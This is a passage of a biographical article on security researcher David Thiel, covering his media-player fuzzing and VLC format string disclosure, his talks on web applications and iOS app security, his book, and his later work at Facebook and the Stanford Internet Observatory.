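# David Thiel's career, from security consulting to the Stanford Internet Observatory

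## Security consulting at iSEC Partners: advisories and conference talks

David Thiel is an American computer security researcher. He worked as a consultant at iSEC Partners, a San Francisco firm that companies hired to find flaws in their software, and then on security at Facebook. He later became chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research programme on the abuse of internet services. He also wrote *iOS Application Security*, a 2016 book on the security of iPhone apps. Stanford University's biography page, *David Thiel*, lists these jobs in that order without years, so most of the dates below come from documents from the time.

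| Employer | Work | Dates on record |
|---|---|---|
| iSEC Partners, from 2010 part of NCC Group | Security consultant, rising to vice president | June 2007 to at least November 2011 |
| Facebook | Security and safety for internet-access projects | By 2016 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Chief technologist | After the observatory's founding in 2019; now a former post |

His career began before the first entry in the table. His speaker biography for an August 2008 talk at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, lists more than 12 years of experience in electronic commerce, government, aerospace and online wagering (InfoconDB, *Living in the RIA World*, 2008). That would mean he started around 1996. The figure is approximate, though. The author note for a 2010 book, as the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln reproduces it, still has "over 12 years", so nobody had updated it. A later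 note for the 2016 book, in O'Reilly's *About the Author*, has "nearly 20 years", which fits a start in 1996 or a little after.

None of these biographies gives the year he joined iSEC or names an earlier employer. The firm opened in 2004, and he was sending advisories from an iSEC address by June 2007, so he joined within about three years of its opening. During that period, on 29 November 2006, Groothuis (2006), in *cvs commit*, welcomed him as a new "ports committer" of FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, and offered to mentor him. Ports committers maintain the project's collection of instructions for building outside software.

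### The firm and its methods

iSEC sold penetration testing, help with secure development, training and reviews of software designs, primarily to Fortune 500 companies, according to Streaming Media's *Players and Codecs Come Under Hacker Scrutiny* (2007). A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system so that its owner can fix what the tester finds. The firm specialised in application security, which means finding and preventing flaws in individual programs, as distinct from the operating system or network beneath them.

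Security testers commonly use fuzzing, in which a tool repeatedly feeds a program malformed input while the tester watches for crashes. A crash often means that the input has corrupted the program's memory, and an attacker can sometimes learn to control that corruption.

### Fuzzing media players

Thiel applied the technique to media players in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2007. In the slides, iSEC Partners' *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Media Software*, he argued that the subject mattered because players are always on, the files come from strangers, most browsers play them automatically, and the software does a lot of parsing, or taking a file apart to find out what it holds. (Thinkst's catalogue entry for the talk is titled *Exposing Vulnerabilities In Media Software* (2007).) Hardly anyone thinks of a song as untrusted, yet most attacks on players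 until then had used crude means, such as overlong playlists and addresses, and few had used the media file itself.

Part of the reason was that modern audio formats defeat simple fuzzers. One such fuzzer, zzuf, changes random bits in whatever a program reads, as Help Net Security's *Multi-purpose fuzzer zzuf* explains. Zzuf's developers had noted that the player VLC was "robust" when tested this way with Vorbis, Theora and FLAC files. Thiel did not take that as evidence of clean code. The Ogg container, the wrapper around Vorbis audio, divides a file into pages, and each page header carries a checksum, a number computed from the bytes of the page. If a single bit changes, the checksum no longer matches, so playback stops and the bad data never reaches the code that runs after the check.

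Fuzzbox, the tool he wrote in the Python language, produced damaged pages with valid checksums. Thiel (2008), in the paper *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Media Software*, sets out how it worked on an Ogg file:

1. Fuzzbox reads a genuine file and splits the first page header into named fields: the four letters "OggS" that mark a page, the version, the header type, the position in the stream and so on. A separate library handles the file's comments, which are name-and-value pairs such as artist or title.
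2. It picks a field at random and fills it with junk. The junk may be one character repeated many times, badly encoded Unicode, a very large integer, a number at the edge of a permitted range, HTML, a web address, or a string of the formatting code `%n`.
3. It packs the fields back into binary form and appends the rest of the original file.
4. It recomputes the checksum. Fuzzbox sets the four checksum bytes to zero and runs through the page, updating a 32-bit number `r` for each byte `b` by the rule `r = (r << 8) ^ T[(r >> 24) ^ b]`, where `T` is a fixed lookup table and `^` means exclusive or. The final `r` goes into the four empty bytes. Thiel borrowed the table from Ogg's own code library, because Ogg does not use the standard checksum that Python already provides.
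5. It starts a player under a debugger and opens the file. If the player crashes, the debugger records the chain of function calls that led there.

Other formats needed less work. Checksums are optional in MP3 files and players often ignore them, so Fuzzbox could damage the audio frames freely. WAV and AIFF files contain almost raw sound, but their headers specify the sample width, frame rate and number of channels. Absurd values in those fields can make a program calculate a number too large for it to store.

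To diagnose one crash, Thiel (2008), in the slides for *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Media Software*, compared the file that caused it with the original. The two differed in the checksum and one other byte, which came just after the Vorbis version number and gave an implausible number of audio channels.

### The VLC flaw, CVE-2007-3316

VLC is a free media player from the VideoLAN project. Fuzzbox had written a row of `%n` codes into the description comment of an Ogg file, and the debugger traced the trouble in VLC to `vasprintf`, a C library function that assembles text from a template. VLC's developers had made a mistake of the same form as this line, where `comment` holds text from the file:

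```c
printf(comment);   /* safe version: printf("%s", comment); */
```

`printf` treats the first item in its brackets as a template. It prints ordinary letters unchanged, but a percent sign starts an instruction. `%s` inserts text, and `%n` writes the number of characters printed so far to a memory address that the programmer should have supplied. If the comment is "Free.", the line works as intended. If the comment is full of `%n`, the programmer has supplied no addresses, so `printf` uses whatever values are in their place and writes there. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who chooses the text carefully can control those writes and run their own code. This flaw, in which a program treats outside text as formatting instructions, is called a format string vulnerability. In the safe version, the programmer supplies the template and `printf` treats the comment only as data.

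Thiel followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software maker privately and publishes once it has had time to fix the flaw. Thiel (2007), in *VLC 0.8.6b format string vulnerability & integer overflow*, gives 5 June 2007 as the day he notified VideoLAN and 21 June as the day of public release. Version 0.8.6c contained the fix. VideoLAN's own advisory, *Format string injection in Vorbis, Theora, SAP and CDDA plugins* (2007), is dated 12 June, but Giobbi (2007), in *VLC Media Player format string vulnerability*, a note for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, puts the first publication on 20 June. VideoLAN may have written its advisory on the 12th and held it back.

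Thiel's private report of the flaw in the Ogg Vorbis code also led VideoLAN's developers to find the same mistake in their code for Theora video, audio CDs and SAP, a protocol that announces streams over a network. The SAP flaw was in one way the worst, because an attacker could exploit it by sending crafted packets, without the victim opening any file, though the feature was off by default in VLC. Giobbi pointed out that VLC also had a browser plug-in, so visiting a malicious web page might be enough to trigger an attack.

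VideoLAN told users who could not upgrade to delete the affected plug-ins or avoid files from untrusted sources. Linux users depended on whoever packaged VLC for their system. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, published its notice, *VLC media player* (2007), on 28 July, more than five weeks after Thiel's advisory.

### What else Fuzzbox found, and the press

The clearest of the other results was in flac123, a small player for FLAC files. When it crashed, the debugger showed an attempt to run code at the address 0x27272727. In base 16, 27 is the character code for an apostrophe, and Fuzzbox had filled the song's title with apostrophes. Text from the file had overwritten the address of the next instruction, a strong sign that an attacker could use a crafted file to run their own code.

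Thiel also found three crashes in libvorbis, a decoder that many players shared, though he thought an attacker could do little more with them than stop the program. One came from a change in the Vorbis specification. Early versions allowed blocks of 8 samples, the final version required at least 64, and different parts of the code assumed different limits. Another came from a case the specification did not cover, so the fix changed both the specification and the code. He also found a memory overflow in how iTunes handled the part of a file that normally holds album art. RealPlayer mishandled AIFF files that a related player, HelixPlayer, already handled correctly.

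Thiel concluded from this that software makers should write fuzzers for their own products. At least one of the vendors had used a commercial static analysis tool, which inspects source code without running it, and by his account the tool missed every bug that Fuzzbox found. That is a reason not to rely on such a tool alone, but it is weak evidence about static analysis in general, since he did not name the product or describe how the vendor had set it up.

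Malicious media files could also threaten software other than media players. Asterisk, a telephone exchange program, supported some of the same audio formats. Thiel could insert a script into phpMp, a web page for controlling a music player, through a media file's tags. He speculated that desktop search tools that index music might also be vulnerable.

The Associated Press published *Hackers find holes in media players* on 3 August 2007. Fox News carried the same report, and The Jerusalem Post ran it as *Serious security flaws found in media players*. Thiel told the agency that he had found flaws in several popular commercial players but would not name them while he was still disclosing the problems to their makers. He knew of no attacks that used the flaws. Jeff Moss, Black Hat's director, said the organisers had picked the talk because audio and video were booming on sites such as YouTube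 and MySpace. The reporter wrongly credited Thiel with unveiling fuzzing as a new technique. Thiel's own slides cite zzuf, an existing fuzzer, and he added one tailored to particular audio formats.

Streaming Media reported that he would name the commercial players later in August, with an updated Fuzzbox. In his 2008 paper he named iTunes and RealPlayer and thanked Apple's security team for its fixes. By then other researchers were finding similar bugs. *Multiple Vulnerabilities In .FLAC File Format and Various Media Applications*, published by the security firm eEye Digital Security in November 2007, described 14 flaws in how various programs processed FLAC files. It is unclear whether Thiel's talk prompted that work, but 14 flaws in one format support his view that the field was underexplored.

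### Web applications on the desktop

In 2008 Thiel turned to rich internet applications (RIAs), a loose term for web programs that store data on the user's machine, work offline or reach parts of the operating system closed to an ordinary page. He prepared a talk on them with Alex Stamos, a founding partner of iSEC who later founded the Stanford Internet Observatory, and their colleague Justine Osborne. The talk was for Black Hat and for DEF CON, where it ran on 8 August. It is unclear how much of the work was his, because Black Hat listed Stamos alone as speaker, InfoconDB lists all three for DEF CON, and the slides do not divide the credit. But the talk does continue one theme of his work from the year before, that the many audio and video decoders inside these platforms give attackers more targets.

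In *Living in the RIA World*, Stamos, Thiel and Osborne (2008) compared five platforms and found very different levels of protection. Microsoft's Silverlight let application code reach the file system only through gateway functions signed by Microsoft. Mozilla's Prism gave a website its own window and refused connections with faulty security certificates, but it let a downloaded bundle run scripts with full browser privileges after showing a dialog that looked like the one for adding a bookmark. Under the draft HTML 5 standard, browsers allowed each web address several 5-megabyte stores, so an attacker whose domain answered to any subdomain could keep storing data under new addresses until the victim's disk was full.

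The three speakers criticized Adobe AIR most harshly. AIR programs ran with all the user's permissions, and a web page could start an installation from inside a Flash movie. Adobe had sensibly restricted code fetched from the internet, which by default ran with roughly the permissions of a web page. The installer was the weak point because it accepted self-signed certificates, which publishers make for themselves, as well as certificates from commercial authorities, which vouch for a publisher's identity. The speakers considered a self-signed certificate no better than no signature.

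They anticipated the objection that Adobe's dialog gave users correct information about what they were installing. They answered that the dialogs of ActiveX, Microsoft's older system for running programs from web pages, had done the same, yet ActiveX had become the main way of planting malware until Microsoft made installation very difficult. Flash was more popular than Internet Explorer had ever been. The argument is an analogy, and the slides contain no count of malicious AIR programs, but in both systems a web page could raise the installation prompt, and enough people would click yes.

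The remedies they put to Adobe were specific:

- change the default choice in the installation dialog
- add a countdown to discourage reflex clicking
- turn on, by default, an existing Windows setting that disabled prompts for unsigned programs
- stop advertising self-signed applications on Adobe's website.

They wanted every platform vendor to refuse self-signed programs unless a developer had switched on a separate setting, and to build an equivalent of ActiveX's "killbits", which block a particular component once it proves dangerous. They admitted that paid certificates would not solve the problem, since they called themselves "professional bad guys" and iSEC had a certificate from Verisign. They advised developers who did not need AIR's access to the machine to use ordinary Flash instead.

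### From senior consultant to vice president

Thiel was a senior security consultant at the time of both talks. By 2010 he was a principal consultant, according to McGraw Hill's page for *Mobile Application Security* (Dwivedi, Clark and Thiel, 2010), a book he wrote with two iSEC colleagues.

On 14 October 2010, NCC Group, a security and software-escrow company on the London Stock Exchange, announced its purchase of iSEC (*Acquisition of leading US security testing business for £14.4m*, 2010). NCC Group would pay £8.1 million at first and up to £6.3 million more over 26 months if iSEC met performance targets, for a maximum of £14.4 million ($22.8 million). iSEC then had over 30 full-time staff, most of them testers, in San Francisco, Seattle and New York. Its revenue in the year to July was $7.8 million.

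NCC Group kept iSEC's management and name. Thiel's conference slides from 4 November 2011, *Secure Development on iOS* (Thiel, 2011), still carry the iSEC label. In January 2014 the firm still used that name when it released RtspFuzzer, a new fuzzer for media players (Haymore and Lynch, 2014, *Announcing the Release of RtspFuzzer*).

According to his Stanford biography, Thiel was a vice president at iSEC and later at NCC Group, where he managed the North American security consulting and research team, coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities and continued to do research and penetration tests himself. The biography doesn't date his promotion, which probably came after the 2010 book, since the book still lists him as a principal consultant. On its page for his later book, *iOS Application Security*, NCC Group describes him only as a former security consultant.

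## Mobile security research and the book iOS Application Security

By 2010 Thiel had added phones to his research. That year McGraw-Hill published *Mobile Application Security*, which he wrote with Himanshu Dwivedi, a co-founder of iSEC, and Chris Clark, another consultant there. His author note for the book, as Akademibokhandeln reproduces it, lists mobile and embedded devices first among his research interests, ahead of media software and web applications.

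*Mobile Application Security* surveyed the mobile market. McGraw Hill lists thirteen chapters, seven of them on a single platform each: Android, the iPhone, Windows Mobile, BlackBerry, Java Mobile Edition, SymbianOS and WebOS. The others cover general issues and services such as Bluetooth, text messages and location. The publisher doesn't credit individual chapters, so Thiel's share is unknown. The iPhone chapter is the most likely to be his, since he listed Mac OS X among his areas of expertise and his co-author Clark was a Windows and mobile specialist, but this is a guess.

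### The 2011 talk

In 2011 Thiel gave a talk called "Secure Development on iOS" at two security conferences, SOURCE Boston and PacSec in Tokyo. He told his audience that he spoke as a penetration tester, not a developer, and that his subject was the security of apps, not of the operating system. He looked for mistakes that app developers had made with Apple's tools, rather than for ways out of the sandbox, the barrier that keeps each app away from other apps' files. He ended with a list that he offered as both a checklist for secure coding and a "penetration tester's hit list".

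**Certificate checks.** When an app connects to a server over HTTPS, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. iOS checks the certificate and by default refuses the connection if the check fails. "So, of course, people turn it off," Thiel wrote. Developers often did this so that an app would accept a self-signed certificate, according to *Evaluating iOS Applications*, a 2012 talk by a co-founder of the British security firm MDSec. With the check off, anyone who controls the network, such as the owner of a rogue Wi-Fi hotspot, can pose as the server and read or change the traffic.

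Thiel told testers to search an app's code for two names. One was `setAllowsAnyHTTPSCertificate`, a private Apple method that developers were not supposed to use. The other was `continueWithoutCredentialForAuthenticationChallenge`, which lets an app continue after a failed certificate check. Some developers evaded Apple's screening for private methods by using a category, an Objective-C feature for adding methods to an existing class. The remedy was to remove these overrides. Testers who need to read an app's encrypted traffic can install their own proxy's certificate on a test phone and leave the app's check in place. Thiel added in a footnote that Apple's default certificate checking was not perfect either, because researchers had described a flaw in it that July.

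When the user switches away from an app, iOS takes a picture of the app's screen and saves it in `Library/Caches/Snapshots`. If the screen showed a bank balance, someone who later gains access to the phone's files can see it in the image, even if the developer wrote no code to save the balance. Thiel's remedy was to clear the screen before iOS takes the picture. iOS notifies an app when it is about to leave the foreground, and the developer can then hide the sensitive fields or cover everything with a splash screen.

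An iOS app can register a URL scheme, such as `myapp://`, so that other apps and web pages can open the app and pass it data. iOS did not prompt the user to confirm this. MDSec gave the example of Skype, whose app also accepted `skype://` addresses without a prompt, so a malicious web page could make the phone place a call.

Another danger arises when two apps register the same scheme. An Apple app takes priority over one from an outside developer. When both came from outside developers, Apple's documentation at the time described the result as "undefined", and Thiel thought the data might go to whichever app had claimed the scheme last. An attacker could therefore publish a harmless-looking game that registers a bank's scheme to intercept messages meant for the bank's app. Thiel advised developers not to put private data in these addresses and to treat whatever arrives through them as untrusted.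 He also pointed them to a newer Apple method that identifies the sending app, which protects against forged requests but doesn't stop messages from going to the wrong app.

### Data that apps leave behind

Thiel spent much of the talk on data that ends up in places an app's developer never considered, such as the web cache. Suppose a banking app requests a statement over HTTPS. The server encrypts the statement, and iOS decrypts it and hands it to the app. By default, iOS also saves a copy on the phone to avoid fetching it again. HTTPS protects the statement on its way to the phone, but not the copy in the cache.

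An app can refuse the copy. Before iOS saves a response, it calls a method in which the app may approve, change or reject what goes into the cache. Thiel's code, slightly condensed here, rejects anything that came over HTTPS:

```objc
- (NSCachedURLResponse *)connection:(NSURLConnection *)connection
                  willCacheResponse:(NSCachedURLResponse *)cachedResponse
{
    if ([[[[cachedResponse response] URL] scheme] isEqual:@"https"])
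        return nil;              // save nothing
    return cachedResponse;       // save as usual
}
```

The `if` line checks the scheme of the response's address, the part before the colon. If it is `https`, the method returns `nil` and iOS has nothing to save. iOS still caches responses sent over plain HTTP. That is a sensible compromise, since anyone on the network could already have read them, but it assumes that the developer has used HTTPS for everything private.

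The pasteboard, which holds whatever the user last copied, also leaks data because apps share it. Thiel criticised a third-party library that let apps log in to Twitter. It watched the pasteboard and treated any seven-digit number there as the user's login PIN. The number might have been something else, and another app could have watched for the PIN in the same way. He had even seen someone suggest using the pasteboard to move private encryption keys between apps. He advised developers to keep secrets off the pasteboard, empty it when the app closes, and disable the copy menu on sensitive fields.

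Passwords belonged in the Keychain, Apple's encrypted store for secrets, rather than in an app's ordinary preferences. MDSec showed that Kik Messenger, a chat app with over a million users, kept each user's name, password and email address in a preferences file. MDSec's speaker concluded that data storage and the protection of network traffic were probably two of the biggest problems in iOS apps, which suggests that Thiel had chosen his examples well.

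During a penetration test, Thiel had also found an app with a format string vulnerability, a type of bug he knew from his work on VLC. Apple's text functions ignored the `%n` code that writes to memory, so an attacker could use them to read memory but not to change it. Ordinary C code in the same app did not have this protection.

### The 2016 book

No Starch Press published *iOS Application Security* on 16 February 2016. MacTech's launch notice, *Recommended Reading iOS Application Security* (2016), lists the book at 296 pages, priced at $49.95, and describes it as written for developers and security specialists. Thiel covered iOS up to version 9, then the current release, and wrote his examples in Objective-C. Penguin Random House lists the contents as follows.

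| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| I. iOS Fundamentals | 1. The iOS Security Model; 2. Objective-C for the Lazy; 3. iOS Application Anatomy |
| II. Security Testing | 4. Building Your Test Platform; 5. Debugging with lldb and Friends; 6. Black-Box Testing |
| III. Security Quirks of the Cocoa API | 7. iOS Networking; 8. Interprocess Communication; 9. iOS-Targeted Web Apps; 10. Data Leakage; 11. Legacy Issues and Baggage from C; 12. Injection Attacks |
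| IV. Keeping Data Safe | 13. Encryption and Authentication; 14. Mobile Privacy Concerns |

Much of this grew out of the 2011 talk, which already had an Objective-C primer, a tour of an app's folders and a section on test equipment. Part III covers the ways developers misuse Cocoa, Apple's set of ready-made building blocks for apps. Chapter 8 includes URL schemes, and chapter 10 includes the leaks described above. The closing chapter on privacy also has a precedent in the talk, where Thiel told developers to record a user's location no more precisely than they needed, and to prune their logs if they didn't want subpoenas from divorce lawyers. In the acknowledgments, Thiel credits Tom Daniels with major contributions to chapter 9.

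In the introduction, Thiel argued that others had written plenty about jailbreaking (removing Apple's restrictions from a phone), flaws in iOS itself and recovering evidence from seized phones, and that applications were the biggest gap. *Book Review* (2012) lends this some support. In it, an app developer recommended *iOS Hacker's Handbook*, a well-known book on the operating system, but thought most of it had no direct relevance to people who write apps.

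Still, the gap was smaller than he made it sound. O'Reilly's *Hacking and Securing iOS Applications* (2012), published four years before Thiel's book, included a part on securing apps. Its chapter *Forensic Trace and Data Leakage* explains how otherwise reasonably secure apps leak data through Apple's keyboard and web caches. Another book from 2016 has a chapter, *Sealing up Side Channel Data Leakage*, on screenshots, the pasteboard, device logs and the keyboard cache. Thiel gave a fuller treatment of a subject that others had begun to cover.

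Alban Diquet was the book's technical reviewer. Alex Stamos, Thiel's former colleague at iSEC and by then chief security officer at Facebook, wrote the foreword. It opens with the US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Riley v. California*, in which Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that phones hold "the privacies of life" for many Americans.

### What has aged since iOS 9

The book's code examples have dated more than its advice. Apple introduced the Swift language in 2014, and most new iPhone apps now use it, so many readers have to translate the examples. Swift also manages memory itself and checks that a program stays within the bounds of a list, which makes the chapter on problems inherited from C less pressing, except for apps that include C libraries. When the book came out, Apple had already deprecated `NSURLConnection`, the class in the caching example. iOS 9 replaced it with `NSURLSession`,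 which gives developers an equivalent way to refuse a cached copy.

Apple has since built some of the remedies into the system. iOS 14 (2020) displays a notice when an app reads something the user copied in another app. iOS 16 (2022) asks for permission first, so users would be alerted to a library that was quietly watching the pasteboard for PINs. With universal links, introduced in iOS 9, an ordinary web address opens a particular app only if the website's owner has approved that app. This avoids the problem of several apps claiming the same URL scheme, although developers can still register such schemes.

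Some authors now put more emphasis on resisting tampering. According to the publisher's description, Reference Global's *iOS Security Through Defensive Techniques* (2026) shows readers how to make apps tamper-proof, with checks that run while the app is in use. Thiel was skeptical of such measures in 2011. He called attempts to disguise a program's code "generally pretty futile" and considered checks for jailbroken phones easy to defeat and not necessarily a good idea. His objection is still reasonable, because an attacker who controls the phone also controls the checks running on it.

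### Reviews and endorsements

Three professional publications reviewed the book favourably, but the comments here are excerpts Penguin Random House chose for its sales page, which may leave out criticism in the full reviews. The reviewer for *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, wrote that every iOS developer needed to read the book "and then act on" it. *Computing Reviews* strongly recommended it to app developers, particularly those who use Objective-C. The review in *Network Security* described it as an excellent foundation for people interested in ethical hacking on mobile devices, and predicted that such work would grow.

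MacTrast's *Book Review* gave the book 4 out of 5 and praised its logical order and readable style. The reviewer had received a free copy and acknowledged not being a programmer, so the review is better evidence about the writing than about the technical advice.

The jacket endorsements come from people who knew Thiel. Stamos, who also wrote the foreword, called the book the most thorough treatment of iOS security then available. Brandon Sterne, a security director at the software company Workday, called Thiel the most skilled iOS security researcher he had worked with. Sterne's comment is useful as a client's or colleague's view of Thiel, but it does not assess the book. Diquet (2016), in *iOS Application Security at No Starch*, called it "a great book" and disclosed that he had been its technical reviewer.

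### The claim that he helped launch the field

According to O'Reilly's author note, Thiel's research and *Mobile Application Security* "helped launch the field of iOS application security". MacTrast's review repeated this almost word for word, so it is not independent support. The claim is weaker for the book than for the research, because only one of the book's thirteen chapters covers the iPhone and Thiel had two co-authors. The book did reach readers outside the industry, and Bharath Padmanabhan presented a workshop based on it in a University of Kansas course in autumn 2012.

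The talk is better evidence, because MDSec's speaker listed only three pieces of previous work on iOS apps: Thiel's talk, *Auditing iPhone and iPad Applications* by Ilja van Sprundel, and *Apple iOS 4 Security Evaluation* by Dino Dai Zovi. Judging by its title, Dai Zovi's work is about the operating system, so Thiel was one of two people on the list who dealt mainly with apps.

The speaker also seems to have used Thiel's slides. He introduced himself in nearly the same words, as a penetration tester rather than a developer. His list of Apple functions prone to format string flaws closely matches Thiel's, and both include `NSAlert`, which is for Mac programs and does not exist on the iPhone. This shared mistake suggests copying, though both men may have copied from a third source.

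Others were also working on app security, some of them before Thiel. MDSec's slides link to a March 2009 post by the security firm TippingPoint on taking apart programs from Apple's App Store, and to a 2011 paper by Nitesh Dhanjani, the source of the Skype example. By July 2010 the press was reporting that Citigroup's banking app had saved account numbers and security codes in a hidden file on customers' phones. The publisher's word "helped" is fair, since Thiel was among the first to set out the common mistakes in apps and their remedies in one place, but "launch" is too strong for a field that several people were entering at about the same time.

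## Facebook Connectivity and the move to Stanford

Thiel probably moved from consulting to Facebook between 2014 and early 2016, based on two versions of the author note for *iOS Application Security*. The early version, which the bookseller Powell's still displays, lists him as a vice president at iSEC Partners. A synopsis on the same page describes coverage of "the upcoming iOS 8", so it predates Apple's release of iOS 8 in September 2014. By February 2016, when the book came out, he worked for the Internet.org Connectivity Lab, according to the author note at O'Reilly. The 2014 date is approximate because the publisher may have written the early note and the synopsis at different times.

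Facebook began the Internet.org campaign in 2013 to bring more of the world online, and the Connectivity Lab did engineering for it. Facebook later ran this kind of work under the name Facebook Connectivity. The aim, according to Thiel's Stanford University biography, was "faster and less expensive internet connectivity" for communities with poor connections or none. Facebook developed much of the technology itself but needed other companies to build and run the networks. In an interview with WIA, a US trade association for wireless infrastructure, a Facebook representative invited companies to work on Facebook's programmes and join the Telecom Infra Project, a group of operators and suppliers looking for new ways to build networks.

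### The four projects

Thiel's biography names four projects: Terragraph, Magma, Express Wi-Fi and Facebook Lite.

Terragraph carried broadband across a city by radio, which avoided the cost of digging up streets to lay cable. Small units on lamp posts and rooftops passed data to one another over millimetre waves, very short radio waves that carry a lot of data over short distances. If one link failed, the data could take another path. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Facebook Hires a Co-Founder of Google’s High-Speed Internet Service*, described it as an ambitious project to bring Wi-Fi to dense urban areas. Equipment makers such as Cambium Networks later sold products using the technology.

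Magma is software for a mobile network's packet core, the part that checks who a subscriber is and connects the phone to the internet. Facebook released it as open source at the Mobile World Congress trade fair in 2019, and operators soon ran live trials, according to OpenAirInterface's *Shah Rahman*, a biography of the engineer who led the team. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, took on Magma in 2021.

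Through Express Wi-Fi, local internet providers sold cheap access at public hotspots. The Hacker News' *Free Facebook Internet* reported that Facebook was testing it in rural India by August 2016. Facebook's previous attempt there, Free Basics, offered free access to a limited set of services, which conflicted with India's rules on net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all internet traffic alike. In Kenya, the hotspots served about 20 towns by April 2018, when Techweez (2018), a Kenyan technology site, raised concerns about the data they collected. Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, wound the programme down in 2022.

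Facebook Lite is a smaller version of the Facebook app for cheap Android phones and slow networks. It came out in 2015 and has passed a billion downloads from Google's app store.

According to his biography, Thiel worked mainly on the security and safety of these projects. The biography doesn't describe his tasks, and no talks, code or posts of his from the Facebook years have turned up.

### Stamos and the founding of the observatory

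Alex Stamos, the iSEC co-founder who had given the 2008 talk on web applications with Thiel, was at Facebook for part of the same period. He became Yahoo's chief information security officer in 2014 and Facebook's chief security officer in June 2015, according to *Cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos joins Stanford University as fellow*, an announcement by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). At Facebook he led the investigation into manipulation of the 2016 US election. He co-wrote "Information Operations and Facebook", published in April 2017, which the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Alex Stamos* describes as the most thorough account of the campaign by a major technology company. He left for Stanford in 2018 and became the founding director of the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) in 2019.

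Thiel and Stamos both worked at iSEC, then Facebook, then the observatory, though Stamos went to Yahoo between iSEC and Facebook. Neither man's biography explains how Thiel came to join the observatory.

The SIO opened on 6 June 2019 with three staff and had a full-time team of ten two years later, according to its own history (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2021). Its first big donation was $5 million from the foundation of Craig Newmark, who founded the classified-advertising site craigslist. The foundation announced the gift on 25 July 2019 in *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time* (Craig Newmark Philanthropies, 2019). The money was for hiring nearly a dozen people with industry experience.

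The observatory's founders wanted to study how people abuse internet services, especially social media, and to use the results in teaching and policy advice. They argued for a new institution partly because political and social scientists had little access to platforms' data, and few had the computing power or technical training to handle it. Astronomers had long pooled their resources to build instruments that none of them could afford alone, and the name "Observatory" was a deliberate reference to astronomy. In the Stanford Internet Observatory's *About the Internet Observatory*, the founders offered to supply data analysis and machine-learning tools to researchers across the university.

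In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time*, Stamos also complained that the public would hear that a company had taken down 500 accounts, but not what anyone could learn from how they operated. The same announcement introduced Renée DiResta, a specialist in online propaganda, as the observatory's first research manager. It also introduced a computer science course on trust and safety, the work of preventing and handling users' abuse of online services.

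### Thiel's arrival and his two titles

Thiel had joined the SIO by January 2021. *Contours and Controversies of Parler* (Thiel, DiResta and colleagues, 2021), a report on the social network published on 28 January, is the earliest dated evidence that he was there. He could have arrived at any time in the preceding year and a half.

He held two titles, Big Data Architect and Chief Technologist. Sources differ on the second. The Global Partnership to End Violence Against Children calls him chief technology officer, and The Stanford Daily's *Deplatforming alt-right social media users helped boost a fringe social platform* uses "chief technical officer". These seem to be loose versions of the same title, since Stanford's own pages consistently use "Chief Technologist".

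Thiel's title, "Big Data Architect," fits the founders' plan to build shared research tools, but few public details describe what he built. According to a Stanford Cyber Policy Center profile, Parker Kasiewicz, a technical research assistant, worked primarily with Thiel on the SIO's data infrastructure. Thiel was also a managing editor of the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, which the observatory had started and which had reached four issues by the end of 2022.

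### "Unheard Voice"

Thiel's Stanford page features *Unheard Voice* (2022), a report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, on covert accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Both signed it only as organisations, so Thiel's part in it is unclear.

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts for breaking their rules on manipulation, then gave the researchers part of the data. Twitter supplied 299,566 tweets posted by 146 accounts between March 2012 and February 2022. Meta's data covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Some of the Twitter accounts had links to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, an overt US government messaging campaign. A later Lawfare article recalled that the researchers concentrated on the covert accounts,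 which contained few clues about who ran them.

They worked in four steps:

1. They read samples of posts, profiles and account data to separate covert accounts from open ones.
2. They found 60,798 active Twitter accounts that followed at least one covert account, and reduced these to the 13,946 with the densest connections to one another.
3. They sorted those followers into 49 clusters by who followed whom, then combined the clusters into larger groups after checking language and interests. Iranian groups made up 45.4% of the map, Arabic-speaking ones 20.6% and the Afghan one 10.6%.
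4. They used the groups to sort the covert accounts by target audience, and compared what each set posted and when.

The map had no Central Asian group, probably because few people there use Twitter. The researchers identified the Central Asian campaign by reading the accounts' posts. It was the busiest of the four campaigns, peaking at almost 200 posts a day around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

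Accounts in the Afghan, Central Asian and Middle Eastern campaigns posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a sign that people weren't posting by hand. The operators also used computer-generated faces for fake people and set up sham news outlets, as earlier Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns had done.

Few people responded to the campaigns. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data were open about their connection to the US military. Two Facebook videos got hundreds of thousands of views, but one was a news item about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert. These numbers are good evidence that the campaigns won few active supporters, but weaker evidence about persuasion, because people can believe a post without clicking anything.

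The researchers did not say who was responsible. Meta listed the United States as the country of origin, and Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain, but neither company shared the technical evidence, so outsiders couldn't check it. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, later described the operations as linked to the Pentagon.

### Clubhouse's data

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Clubhouse in China* (February 2021), an analysis of the live voice chat app Clubhouse, is much closer to Thiel's earlier work on iPhone apps. It attributes the findings to "SIO analysts", so it isn't clear which parts were his.

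People in mainland China could briefly use Clubhouse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the detention camps in Xinjiang, until Chinese censors blocked it on 8 February. The analysts wanted to know whether the government could have identified the speakers or listened in.

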